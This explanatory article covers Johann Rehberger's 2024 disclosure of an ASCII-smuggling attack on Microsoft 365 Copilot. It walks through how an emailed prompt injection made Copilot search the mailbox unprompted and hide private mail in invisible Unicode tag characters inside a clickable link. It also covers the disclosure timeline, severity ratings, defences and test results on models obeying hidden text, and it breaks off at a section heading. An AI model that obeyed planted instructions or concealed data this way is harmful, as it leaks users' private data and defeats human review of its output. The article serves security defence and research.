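# The 2024 ASCII-smuggling disclosure in Microsoft 365 Copilot

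## Copilot, prompt injection and invisible text

In August 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed a chain of weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. An attacker's email could make the assistant look up other messages in the recipient's mailbox and put their contents, as invisible characters, into a link for the recipient to click. Rehberger presented the attack on 24 August at HITCON, a hacker conference in Taiwan. He published a written account, *Microsoft Copilot*, on his blog, Embrace The Red, on 26 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*.

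Microsoft has since patched the flaw. Rehberger said that the techniques in the chain were less than two years old. The invisible characters themselves, however, date from the 1990s.

### What Copilot can read

Microsoft 365 Copilot ("Copilot") connects a large language model to programs such as Word and PowerPoint, and to Microsoft Graph, the service that gives software access to an organisation's emails, chats and documents. Microsoft restricts Copilot to content that the user already has permission to open. According to Microsoft, Copilot returns encrypted content only if the user also has at least the right to view it.

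This restriction works well against a curious colleague, because an employee who cannot open the personnel files cannot get at them through Copilot either. It does much less against an outsider who emails the employee. Employees have permission to read their incoming mail, so Copilot can read the outsider's email along with everything else in the mailbox. If Copilot then acts on instructions in that email, it does so with the employee's permissions.

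Whether Copilot acts on instructions in an email depends on how the email reaches the model. According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot searches for relevant material and gives the model a prompt containing what it found, the user's request and details of what the user is working on. When someone asks for a summary of an email, the model's context (all the text it has when it writes an answer) holds Microsoft's standing instructions, the request and the email in a single stream. A developer can put labels around the email to mark it as material to summarise, but the labels are also just text, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

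### Instructions that arrive as data

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier compares this problem to one in the old American telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Someone who whistled the right tone into the handset could therefore control the switch. AT&T fixed this by redesigning the system. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, sent commands over a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

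Language models have no such second channel. This allows prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no right to instruct it. Cisco gives the example of a small program that translates English into French. The developer's prompt tells the model to translate whatever follows, and the program adds the user's words underneath. The model will translate a question about where the library is, but if the user tells it to ignore the translation and print something else, it may well do so, because the developer's and user's instructions reach it as one input.

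In this direct form of the attack, the person typing is the attacker. According to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), the company Preamble reported the behaviour to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". The researcher Riley Goodside drew wider attention to it that year, and the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection".

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the assistant processes, such as a web page, shared document or email, and the user is the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that earlier work had assumed an attacker with direct access to the model, whereas an assistant that retrieves material can pick up instructions from anyone able to place text where it will look. They compared processing untrusted material to running a stranger's program. In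 one of their tests, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, read a web page from the Edge browser's sidebar and followed instructions on the page that were invisible to the human visitor.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products then being released almost daily. They named email as a way to deliver instructions and described an attack in which a personal assistant reads a malicious message, gathers private data and sends it out. Rehberger reported a similar working attack to Microsoft the following year.

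Prompt injection differs from older software flaws like SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers have precise rules for preventing SQL injection, but Rehberger stresses that no equivalent rules exist for prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the same position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. It wrote that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, and that developers make a mistake when they treat the model's response as if such a boundary existed.

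### Rehberger's earlier work on Microsoft's assistants

Rehberger publishes his findings on the blog Embrace The Red, and most of them concern products already in use. One group deals with exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls. An attacker who has taken over an assistant's answers can mislead the user, but needs exfiltration to steal data.

In 2023 Rehberger found such an exit in Bing Chat. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains how it worked. The chatbot could include images in its answers by writing out their web addresses, and the user's browser would then fetch the images. A web address can carry extra text at its end, which the server receives along with the request. Instructions planted on a web page could therefore make Bing Chat write an image address that belonged to the attacker and ended in words taken from the page or the conversation.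 The browser sent those words to the attacker when it loaded the image. This made the attack zero-click, meaning that the victim had to do nothing beyond using the product normally.

In Rehberger's demonstration, the planted text took control immediately and, after two more turns of conversation, sent his server an encoded summary that included a secret he had placed further down the page. He noted that a reader's comment or an advertisement could have carried the instructions.

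Rehberger reported the problem on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him that it had fixed it. His tests no longer worked. As far as he could tell from outside, at least part of the reason was a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites it may load material from. The policy he saw allowed images from only four addresses, all belonging to Bing. This blocked one way of getting data out, but prompt injection itself remained possible. He names eleven products in which he found and reported the same weakness, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard.

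Once Rehberger could make Copilot fetch private mail, he still had to get it out. According to Embrace The Red, he ruled out images because of the earlier fix, so he used a link that the user would have to click. This method is worse for an attacker because it needs the victim's cooperation, and a person who sees a sales figure or a login code in a web address has a reason not to click. Invisible text removed that reason by hiding the data from the user.

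Rehberger had also been testing how precisely an attacker could target individual Copilot users. Copilot's context includes the user's name, job title and manager, so an injected instruction can depend on who is reading. For *Who Am I?*, an early 2024 post on Embrace The Red, he sent himself and two friends the same email, a biography of Albert Einstein with added instructions. Each then asked Copilot about it. Rehberger got a greeting from "Copirate", the pirate persona of his demonstrations. One friend got a message refusing access. The other got a summary of Einstein's life in which the University of Washington replaced the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology.

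The test involved only three readers of one email, so it demonstrated the technique but didn't measure its reliability. Rehberger himself wrote that models mostly, but not always, follow instructions. Still, the test showed that a worrying attack was practical, in which an email behaves normally for everyone in a company until the chief executive opens it. Microsoft replied that the matter did not require immediate servicing. Rehberger later listed a condition based on who opens the email as an optional part of the August 2024 attack.

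### Unicode tag characters

Computers store text as numbers. ASCII, an early standard, assigns numbers to the English letters, the digits and common punctuation. Unicode does the same for the world's writing systems and gives each character a code point, written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal (base 16) number. The Unicode tag characters, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, are effectively an invisible copy of ASCII.

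Whistler and Adams (1999) proposed the Unicode tag characters in *Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* to mark which language plain text is in, so that a spelling checker could choose the right dictionary or a speech program the right pronunciation. They proposed 97 characters: copies of the 94 printable ASCII characters and the space, one character to announce a language tag, and one to cancel it. To mark a passage as Japanese, a program would insert the announcing character and then the tag versions of "j" and "a".

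Because these characters carry information about the text and are not part of its wording, Whistler and Adams specified that they have no visible form, and that a program which does not interpret tags should leave them in place. Both rules made sense for marking language, but together they also made the characters useful for hiding text, since the reader sees nothing and the characters can survive as the text passes from one program to another. In the proposal's security section, Whistler and Adams wrote only that there were no known issues. They did mention that a program might prefer to recognise the whole range and strip it out, which is the filter Rehberger recommended 25 years later.

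The Unicode Consortium came to recommend strongly against tagging languages this way, and *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* (Whistler, Adams and colleagues, 2010) marked the original proposal as historic. The characters gained a second use in 2017, in emoji. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag, tag characters that spell out a region code ("gbeng" for England) and the cancelling character. A phone that supports the sequence displays the corresponding flag.

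Software that doesn't support tags draws the black flag and leaves out the rest. If no flag comes first, it draws nothing. *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2025) advises programs that support tag sequences to show a "missing emoji" sign when a sequence is malformed, but that advice cannot help in a program that ignores tags.

The conversion from visible to invisible text is one addition:

tag code point = U+E0000 + ASCII code

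In the word "Hi", the capital H is U+0048, so its tag version is U+E0048. The small i is U+0069, so its tag version is U+E0069. Any program that subtracts E0000 from each tag code point in sequence recovers "Hi", while a typical screen shows an empty space or no space at all.

In October 2024 the linguistics blog Language Log published a longer example in *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. The example file appeared in a browser as a pair of square brackets with nothing between them, but a script that printed each code point revealed the words "Language Log" inside. Several readers reported seeing a string of garbled symbols instead, because their browsers had misidentified the file's encoding. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that it would be safer if software always displayed tag characters as gibberish.

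### Models that read and write invisible text

A human reader misses the hidden "Hi" because the screen does not display it. A language model receives the text's code points, converted into tokens, so its input includes the invisible characters along with the visible ones.

On 11 January 2024 Goodside showed that ChatGPT could read invisible tag characters as English. He pasted in ordinary-looking text with instructions hidden in these characters, and ChatGPT followed the instructions by making a picture with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Robust Intelligence (2024), the security company that first published the translation example on Cisco's blog, added that a Twitter user soon found the same weakness in Grok, Twitter's chatbot.

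Why models can do this is less certain, since an H and a tag H are different characters to a computer. Rehberger conjectured that the training data had contained tag characters, so the models had learned to handle them, but he offered no test of this. Rich Harang suggested, and Cisco repeated, that the tokenizer, which cuts text into units for the model, splits each invisible character into a tag part and the original letter. The way computers store these characters makes this plausible. In UTF-8, the most common storage format, the tag versions of H and i each take up four bytes, and only the last byte varies with the letter. A model would still have to learn somewhere which final byte goes with which letter, so both explanations may be partly right.

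Others soon noticed that models can write such text as well as read it. Rehberger credits this observation to Kai Greshake, first author on the 2023 paper on indirect injection. It was the more important of the two discoveries for the attack on Copilot, because a model that writes tag characters can hide stolen data on its way out. A model that reads them lets an attacker hide instructions on their way in, which a white font in an email can also do.

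By 14 January Rehberger had published a web page that converts ordinary text into tag characters and back. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* introduced the page, which let anyone paste in a suspicious passage and check it for hidden tag characters. He also built a customised version of ChatGPT that printed a user's words as invisible text between two visible markers, to show that the output contained hidden text. A few weeks later, in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, he used the name "ASCII Smuggling" for sending hidden messages into or out of a model in tag characters.

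His January post also raised a problem for the common safeguard of requiring a person to approve what an AI system does. A person checking text before forwarding it or letting an assistant act on it can judge only what the screen displays.

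## How the attack moved private mail to an outside server

The attack took seven steps, from the victim receiving one email to the attacker reading a different one. The victim asked Copilot about the first email and clicked a link in its answer, and Copilot carried out most of the other steps.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The attacker first sends an email that contains instructions for Copilot. A shared document also works, and Embrace The Red notes that an attacker can share one with people who never asked for it. The message needs no attachment or program. Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry an indirect prompt injection. A mail filter could stop the attack at this stage, but it would have to recognise that ordinary sentences in the message were meant as instructions for an assistant. In TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt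 injections*, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, said that an email with malware would probably never reach the inbox, and he wanted the same protection against hidden instructions.

The message has no effect until the victim asks Copilot about it and Copilot loads it into its context. In Rehberger's published example, the instructions apply when someone asks for the key points, an ordinary request. A victim who read the email without Copilot would be safe, but has no reason to take that precaution. An organisation could also block Copilot from reading any outside mail, but this would make the product much less useful.

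Copilot's context now contains both the victim's request and the attacker's instructions, and Copilot follows the attacker's. It abandons the summary, calls itself "Copirate" and starts the task in the email. This takeover did not surprise Rehberger, who had already used a Word document to make Copilot pose as a scammer called "Microsoft Defender for Copirate". Preventing it would require a model that can always distinguish instructions from the content it is processing, and no one knew how to build one.

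Johann Rehberger, who disclosed the attack, was surprised that Copilot followed the email's instruction to search the mailbox. Copilot made this tool call without asking the victim. It found a second email, which the victim had permission to read, and added the contents to its context. The attacker needed some idea of what to look for. The published example identifies the second email by its subject line and date. If Copilot had asked for approval first, the victim could have noticed that it was searching for login codes in response to a request for key points.

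Copilot next writes the second email's text as tag characters at the end of a web address that belongs to the attacker. Rehberger's email included a worked example of the conversion to help Copilot get it right. At this point the private text is still inside Microsoft's service. Software that deleted tag characters from Copilot's answers would have removed the hidden text from the address, but the attacker could then have tried again with visible text.

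The interface displays the address in Copilot's answer as an ordinary link, along with an invitation to click it for details. Hovering the pointer over the link shows that something looks wrong, but the readable part of the address is short and contains nothing private. If the interface had displayed links to unfamiliar sites as plain text, or left them out, the victim would have had nothing to click.

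When the victim clicks the link, the browser requests a page from the attacker's server and sends the full address, including the invisible part. Web addresses can contain only a limited set of characters, so the browser replaces each tag character with a code for its four bytes. The tag version of H becomes %F3%A0%81%88, so the "Hi" in the earlier example takes up 24 characters in the request. The attacker converts these codes back into letters to read the email, which Rehberger did with his ASCII Smuggler page. A company firewall that blocked the attacker's site could have stopped the request.

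Rehberger also described a variant in which the link opens a new email to the attacker, with the stolen text hidden in the recipient's address. He found that this worked in some email programs.

### The sales figures and the login codes

Rehberger sent Microsoft two demonstrations, one in which he took sales figures from the victim's mail and one in which he took login codes for Slack, the workplace chat service. In both, he used his decoder to recover the data from the link. The demonstrations showed that the whole attack chain worked on the product Microsoft was selling at the time.

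The attacker did not need access to Slack, because Slack had emailed the user multi-factor authentication codes and Copilot found them in the mailbox. A service sends these codes to confirm that the person logging in is the account's owner. They expire quickly, so a thief would have to be trying to log in at about the time the victim questioned Copilot and clicked the link. Sales figures stay sensitive for longer, so they are probably the more realistic target for an attack that has to wait for the victim to take both steps.

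Rehberger called the exploit reliable but published no success rate or number of attempts. Copilot had to follow several instructions in a row and then convert the text without mistakes. A login code with one wrong digit would be useless, though a sales report with a few errors might still be useful.

There are no known victims. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, calls the attack "realized" and says it led directly to data theft. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated, and it appears to misreport Rehberger's demonstration as a crime.

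Microsoft (2026) later searched email for tag characters while looking for attacks on AI assistants. Once the search excluded the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, most of the remaining messages came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers running tests. On 9 February 2026, the daily count jumped to more than 1.3 million because of a phishing campaign about business loans, whose senders used the characters to disguise financial words from mail filters. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no hidden instructions for an AI.

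This is weak evidence about the Copilot flaw. The published counts begin in 2026, well after the patch, so they cannot rule out an attack in early 2024. Such a search could also miss some versions of the attack, because an attacker's email might not contain tag characters. Rehberger's email contained them because it included a worked example.

### What the invisible characters added

The characters in the link spelled out the victim's own email, and clicking the link made the browser request a page, as with any link. The link contained no malicious code, but some press accounts got the characters' role wrong. In SC Media's *'ASCII Smuggling' attack exposes sensitive Microsoft Copilot data*, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said that the characters let attackers hide malicious code in harmless-looking text.

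Posey (2024), in *How Microsoft Protects Copilot Against ASCII Smuggling Attacks*, imagined an attacker using the invisible characters to send Copilot secret instructions, such as looking for passwords and quietly forwarding the email. Goodside's test on ChatGPT suggests that instructions could be sent this way, but in Rehberger's attack the characters mainly carried stolen data out. Rehberger treated hiding his instructions as optional. Hiding them may not matter much, since people who ask for a summary often want to avoid reading the message.

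The visible part of Copilot's answer enticed the user to click, and the invisible characters only removed a reason for suspicion. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024) instead described ASCII smuggling itself as a way to "entice" the user into clicking.

The attack could have worked without invisible characters. Copilot could have put the sales figures in the address as ordinary text, or in a standard encoding such as base64, which looks like the strings of letters and numbers in many harmless links. Rehberger later listed clickable links as a separate way of leaking data, with ASCII smuggling as a refinement. He mentioned that Amazon Q for Business, another workplace assistant, had a similar weakness, which Amazon fixed by no longer displaying links. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) also lists links that the victim must click as one way for data to reach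 an attacker, and gives an example involving Slack's AI assistant.

The mailbox search mattered more than the tag characters, because without it the attacker could have taken only what was already in Copilot's context, as in Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bing Chat. That might still have included something valuable, but the attacker could not have chosen a different email to steal. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives a more general test, under which a system is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot met all three conditions, none of which requires tag characters.

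Bargury's separate work on Copilot shows that a link can leak information without containing invisible text. Bargury, a former security architect at Microsoft, presented it at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 8 August 2024 (Schwartz, *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, 2024), 16 days before Rehberger's talk in Taiwan. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* credits his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat with a demonstration that leaked company data through Bing search results.

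Willison, in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, describes a video of such an attack. The victim asks Copilot to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions. Copilot checks the company's files to see whether quarterly earnings were above a certain figure, then offers a link, supposedly to the summary, that leads to one of two pages on Bargury's website. The attacker learns whether the answer was yes or no from which page the victim visits.

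Both attacks relied on a hidden or unnoticed instruction, an automatic search and a click. Rehberger's link could hold the text of an email. Bargury's revealed only a single yes or no, though even that can be valuable if it concerns a company's earnings before they are public.

Other Zenity demonstrations did not aim to extract data. In one, Copilot replaced the bank details in its answer with the attacker's while still citing the genuine document. The victim would lose money by paying the wrong account, without having to click anything.

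### How much protection the click gave

The need for a click makes an attack less dangerous, because the victim may ignore the link, become suspicious or close the window. Microsoft's severity scale for AI flaws accordingly rates data theft by prompt injection as "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "Important" if it takes one or more clicks. By that measure, Rehberger's attack chain was less serious than EchoLeak, a zero-click attack on Copilot that researchers reported in 2025.

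Office workers learn to distrust links in emails from strangers, but the victim had less reason to be careful here because the link appeared in Copilot's own window, in reply to a question the worker had just asked. The security company Permiso, which tested false security alerts in Copilot's email summaries, uses the term "trust transfer" for users treating the assistant's output as coming from the system even when an attacker has shaped it. Permiso's Andi Ahmeti, whom Underhill (2026) quotes in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, said the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the text became once it appeared in Copilot's output. Ahmeti was judging his own test. A count of how many people clicked would be better evidence, but neither Permiso nor Rehberger provided one for their attacks.

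An attacker can also email many people at once. Suppose one recipient in fifty would both ask Copilot about the email and click the link, and that Copilot always followed the instructions. An email to 100 employees would then have about an 87% chance of working on at least one. The real figures could be far lower, but a large company may still be at risk even if most of its employees would not click.

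Invisible text also made the user's click a weaker safeguard, as Rehberger's January post had warned. Microsoft relies on the user's consent for some actions that it cannot otherwise make safe. For example, the user must approve and send any email that Copilot drafts in Outlook. But a user who clicked Rehberger's link could not see the email they were sending inside it.

Microsoft can rate an attack critical even if it needs a click. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (The Hacker News, June 2026) describes SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that the security company Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could have exposed emails, files and login codes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity score.

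## The reports to Microsoft and the fix

On 17 January 2024, days after he published his ASCII Smuggler page, Rehberger told the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling. MSRC, which rates reported security flaws, closed his ticket the next day as low severity. Rehberger objected that the weakness would deserve a higher rating if chained with other flaws, and by his account nobody replied.

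### From the first report to the talk

These dates come from the log Rehberger published on Embrace The Red, which gives his side of the exchange. On 10 February he opened a new ticket with the full attack and the sales-figures demonstration, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. He sent the second demonstration, with the Slack login codes, on 14 March. The sales figures were probably enough to make Microsoft reconsider, since it had opened its case a month before it saw the login codes. Infosecurity Magazine, however, suggested that evidence such as the login codes prompted the change.

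On 8 April Rehberger told Microsoft that he intended to present the attack at HackSpaceCon, a security conference. The next day, Microsoft asked for time until the end of May to finish and roll out the fix, and on 10 April he agreed to leave the flaw out of his talk. When he asked in mid-May whether the work was on schedule, MSRC replied on 16 May that the team was still working on a "comprehensive fix".

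He recorded no message at the end of May. On 2 July he asked about the case again because his demonstration no longer worked, and on 27 July he wrote that he meant to publish in August. Microsoft then asked for a draft of his post and time to review it. On 22 August MSRC told him it had no concerns about the post or its publication. He gave the HITCON talk two days later and published the post on 26 August.

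The talk came 220 days after the first report and 196 days after the full one. Rehberger's July note came 143 days after the full report, though the demonstration may have stopped working some time before he noticed. In 2023, Microsoft had fixed the Bing Chat image flaw in only 68 days. A later Copilot flaw took about as long to fix as the 2024 one. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger reported it on 16 October 2025 and Microsoft resolved it 140 days later, on 5 March 2026.

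Rehberger did not publish the working chain in April, but most of its parts were already public. Anyone could read about ASCII smuggling from January, and about indirect prompt injection and hiding data in web addresses from 2023. A capable attacker could have combined them while Microsoft worked on the fix.

### Why the first rating was low

Microsoft publishes the scales that MSRC uses to rate flaws, and in August 2023 it announced one for AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. It used the term "command injection" for instructions that make a model depart from its intended behaviour. Getting text into a model's prompt counted as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed what the model did, for instance by making it perform a completely different task. Microsoft excluded cases in which only the attacker saw the altered answer, and gave higher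 ratings when the answer reached other users.

By November 2024 Microsoft had revised the scale. It now uses the name "prompt injection", cites Rehberger's 2023 work, and bases the rating for data theft on whether the victim has to click. Microsoft separately assesses cases where an attacker can only influence the model's output, which it calls "content-related issues". The date of the revision is unclear, so the August 2023 announcement is the best available guide to the rules in January 2024.

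The full attack would have counted as a vulnerability under both versions, and as "Important" under the revised one because it needed a click. Rehberger does not report what rating Microsoft finally gave it.

The January report is harder to rate because it concerned only the hidden characters. Asking Copilot for invisible text harms nobody. Stealing data also requires the rest of the chain, and Rehberger mentions none of it in his log entry for 17 January. Microsoft bases severity for online services on the sensitivity of the data that a flaw exposes, and also considers how easily an attacker could exploit it. Hidden characters alone expose no data. MSRC also has to rate what a report demonstrates, because almost any oddity in a program could contribute to some attack, and assuming the worst combination would make nearly everything severe.

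The rest of Rehberger's attack chain was easier to foresee. Copilot normally displayed clickable links. Microsoft knew that prompt injection worked on its assistants, and it had known since the Bing Chat report that a web address could carry data to an attacker. Hidden characters made the data in the link harder to notice.

Microsoft accepts similar reasoning for Windows. If an attacker can combine a flaw with "By-Design" behaviour to do something more serious, Microsoft (2021) rates the flaw by that result. The current Windows scale also lists clicking a link among the simple actions that Microsoft does not regard as "extensive user interaction". The December 2024 terms of Microsoft's AI bounty programme, which pays researchers for reports, similarly exclude flaws that only redirect a user to another web address, unless the researcher combines them with another vulnerability to produce a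 more severe one.

The Windows rule only partly supports Rehberger's objection. Copilot is an online service with its own severity scales, and his chain combined an intended feature, clickable links, with several weaknesses, such as Copilot following instructions in a stranger's email. Still, the rule makes it hard to argue that MSRC should always judge a flaw in isolation.

Microsoft's low rating was reasonable for the ticket as Rehberger described it. Not answering his objection was a worse decision, because a short exchange about links might have revealed the larger problem in January. He instead built the whole attack himself and reported it 23 days later. Another researcher might have stopped, especially one working for money. Under the December 2024 bounty terms, a flaw rated low or moderate earned nothing.

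### What Microsoft changed

Rehberger had recommended to Microsoft that Copilot stop interpreting and displaying tag characters, stop making tool calls automatically, and ideally stop displaying clickable links. From outside the company, he could see signs of only the last change. In his August post, he wrote that links seemed to have been missing from Copilot's answers for a few months. The exploits he had sent in January and February no longer worked, although prompt injection still did.

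A failed demonstration shows that some step in the attack no longer works, but not which one. The missing links would be enough to explain the failure, but Rehberger would have seen the same result if Microsoft had also started deleting tag characters or blocked some feature of his particular emails. Microsoft apparently did not end automatic searches, since a planted instruction could still make Copilot look up an email in the attacks he reported in late 2025.

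The date of the fix is also approximate. Rehberger's December 2024 paper put it in July, when he told Microsoft that his demonstration had failed. But if links had already been missing for "a few months" by late August, Microsoft may have made that change in May or June, close to its original deadline. *Microsoft Copilot Fixes ASCII Smuggling Vulnerability* (Asokan, 2024) reported that Microsoft had told Rehberger of the fix. Rehberger's log contains no such message, though MSRC's approval of the post in August implies that it considered the matter closed.

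MSRC came closest to explaining the fix in July 2025, in an article on indirect prompt injection. Microsoft credited Rehberger for the earlier image flaw and said it had blocked that way of taking data out. It had also taken similar steps against other methods, "such as the generation of certain untrusted links". This fits what Rehberger saw in 2024, but Microsoft did not connect the remark to his Copilot report, give a date, or specify which links it meant.

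In the same article, Microsoft wrote that it looks for variants of each reported flaw. But in February 2024, after Microsoft's 2023 fix for images, Copilot was still displaying clickable links, which are an obvious variant. Microsoft may have overlooked them or considered the need for a click sufficient protection.

### CVE number, bounty and public comment

Security teams use CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of flaws, to make sure they are discussing the same problem. Neither Rehberger's post nor the report in The Hacker News gives one for the 2024 flaw, and Rehberger does not mention a bounty. He might have received a bounty without saying so, but his account of the later Copilot flaws lists both a number, CVE-2026-24299, and a bounty that Microsoft awarded on 17 December 2025.

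The lack of a number would not have been unusual for a flaw in an online service. Entries from January 2025 on Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page name people who reported such flaws, with a dash in the reference column.

A bounty would probably have come from Microsoft's general programme for Microsoft 365. Microsoft's AI bounty programme began in October 2023 and covered Bing and the consumer versions of Copilot by December 2024, with awards of $4,000 to $30,000. Microsoft considered reports about related online services under the Microsoft 365 programme instead. By May 2026, Microsoft had a bounty programme specifically for Microsoft 365 Copilot, open to researchers who test it with a work or school account.

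Microsoft made no known statement to the press about the 2024 flaw. Two days after Rehberger's post, Asokan reported that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Infosecurity Magazine and The Hacker News relied on Rehberger's account and quoted nothing from Microsoft about the fix.

### The cost of an unexplained fix

Rehberger asked MSRC to share details of the fix so that others in the industry could learn from it, but received no answer.

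Other developers still had his three recommendations, and they could stop displaying links, as Amazon had. But they lacked Microsoft's experience of trying such measures on a large office product. Microsoft spent more than three months on the fix, and they could have learned from an account of that work whether removing links was enough, or which useful functions suffered. An assistant that shows no links, for example, has trouble directing users to its sources. Customers also could not tell whether the fix covered Copilot in every program where their staff used it.

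Journalists also had few details about the fix. Going by its title, Posey's October 2024 column was about how Microsoft protects Copilot against ASCII smuggling, but he could report only that Microsoft had fixed the problem. Asokan presented Rehberger's recommendations as advice to Copilot's users, telling them not to "interpret or render" tag characters. Rehberger had addressed this advice to Microsoft, which controls how Copilot displays text.

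Microsoft may have had good reasons to say little. It could change Copilot on its own servers, so customers had no update to install and less need for a notice. A detailed description of a filter also helps attackers find what it misses. A method that fails against one company's assistant may still work against another's. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* raised that possibility about a different Copilot flaw in August 2026.

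These reasons are strong if Microsoft trained a filter to recognise malicious text, but weak if it only stopped displaying links to unfamiliar sites, because anyone using Copilot could discover that. Microsoft disclosed about this much in its July 2025 remark on untrusted links. Telling Rehberger something similar in August 2024 would have answered part of his question at little risk.

Microsoft has continued to describe its protections in general terms. In a 2026 article on companies that plant instructions in AI assistants to promote their products, it wrote that it keeps adding protections to Copilot and that, in multiple cases, previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. Rehberger had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier after rerunning his old exploits.

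Microsoft is nevertheless better organised than most AI companies to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws explicitly. Policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times, ten times to accept reports of it and four times to exclude them. The researchers placed Microsoft among nine "active supporters" of AI security research, and Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample.

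Microsoft has unusually detailed rules, but Rehberger still encountered a dispute over severity and long silences. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who report flaws complain of the same problems and of limited feedback. Their study concerns how companies receive reports and does not measure how often companies explain their fixes. They also describe a case that resembles Rehberger's first report. Boucher and colleagues had warned several companies that a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding could be used to attack their language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time.

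## Defences for AI assistants and how they have held up

Rehberger advised Microsoft to remove hidden characters, stop displaying links and stop making tool calls automatically. Each would have interrupted the 2024 attack at a different step, but each also makes an assistant a little less useful. Later research and later attacks on Copilot give some indication of how well these defences work.

### Removing hidden characters

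A developer can delete tag characters from incoming emails and documents to keep hidden instructions from reaching the model, and from the model's answers to keep hidden data from leaking. The filter is a few lines of ordinary code and works the same way whatever the model does. It does little harm to legitimate text, which uses these characters mainly in three flag emojis. According to Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, a few AI companies have already fixed the problem in their APIs.

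Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often models obey text that people cannot see. He wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a wrong answer. He encoded the instruction either in tag characters or in a binary code made of two other invisible characters. The model got no help in some runs, while in others the system prompt mentioned the hidden text or explained how to decode it. Graves also ran the questions with and without a tool that let the model run Python code. He collected 8,308 outputs from five models and counted how often a model gave only the hidden answer.

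| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool matters because a model that can run code can decode the characters with a short program. But the percentages combine both codes and all levels of help, and the help also had a large effect. With neither the tool nor a hint, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, models complied 0% to 11% of the time. With both the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed hidden tag text every time. GPT-5.2 almost never followed tag text but followed instructions hidden in the binary code in about 70% of cases.

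The low figures are the closest match to the Copilot attack, because an outsider who can only send an email has no access to the system prompt. Adding decoding directions to the email would gain the outsider little, since someone who can write visible directions could write the whole instruction visibly. Hidden incoming text is therefore a fairly small part of Copilot's problem. It is a bigger concern for agents that run code and take some of their instructions from outside sources.

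Graves tested whether models read hidden text, but the Copilot attack needed a model to write it. The closest evidence on writing is an informal trial in *Sneaky Bits*, where Rehberger asked chatbots to write a hidden message in a binary code. ChatGPT 4.5 succeeded with a code tool, while ChatGPT and Grok gave mixed results without one.

The binary codes also show why a filter that deletes only tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) is incomplete. Unicode contains many other invisible characters, and any two of them can stand for 0 and 1, which is enough to encode any message. There are also 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte.

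Binary codes need many hidden characters, which makes them easier to detect or block. In Rehberger's version, "Hi" takes 16 invisible characters, which take up 144 characters in a web address, whereas the same word in tag characters takes up 24. He recommends limiting the length of inputs and outputs and flagging messages that contain many hidden characters. Both measures would work better against the theft of a sales report than of a six-digit login code, which is much shorter.

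Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary text. Some Indic scripts use a zero-width joiner to change how neighbouring letters combine, and many emoji use the same character to join several symbols. Other emoji need variation selectors, and some languages use invisible marks to control text direction. Graves therefore recommends filtering the specific patterns that carry hidden messages, but developers can only filter patterns that someone has already noticed.

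### Closing the ways out

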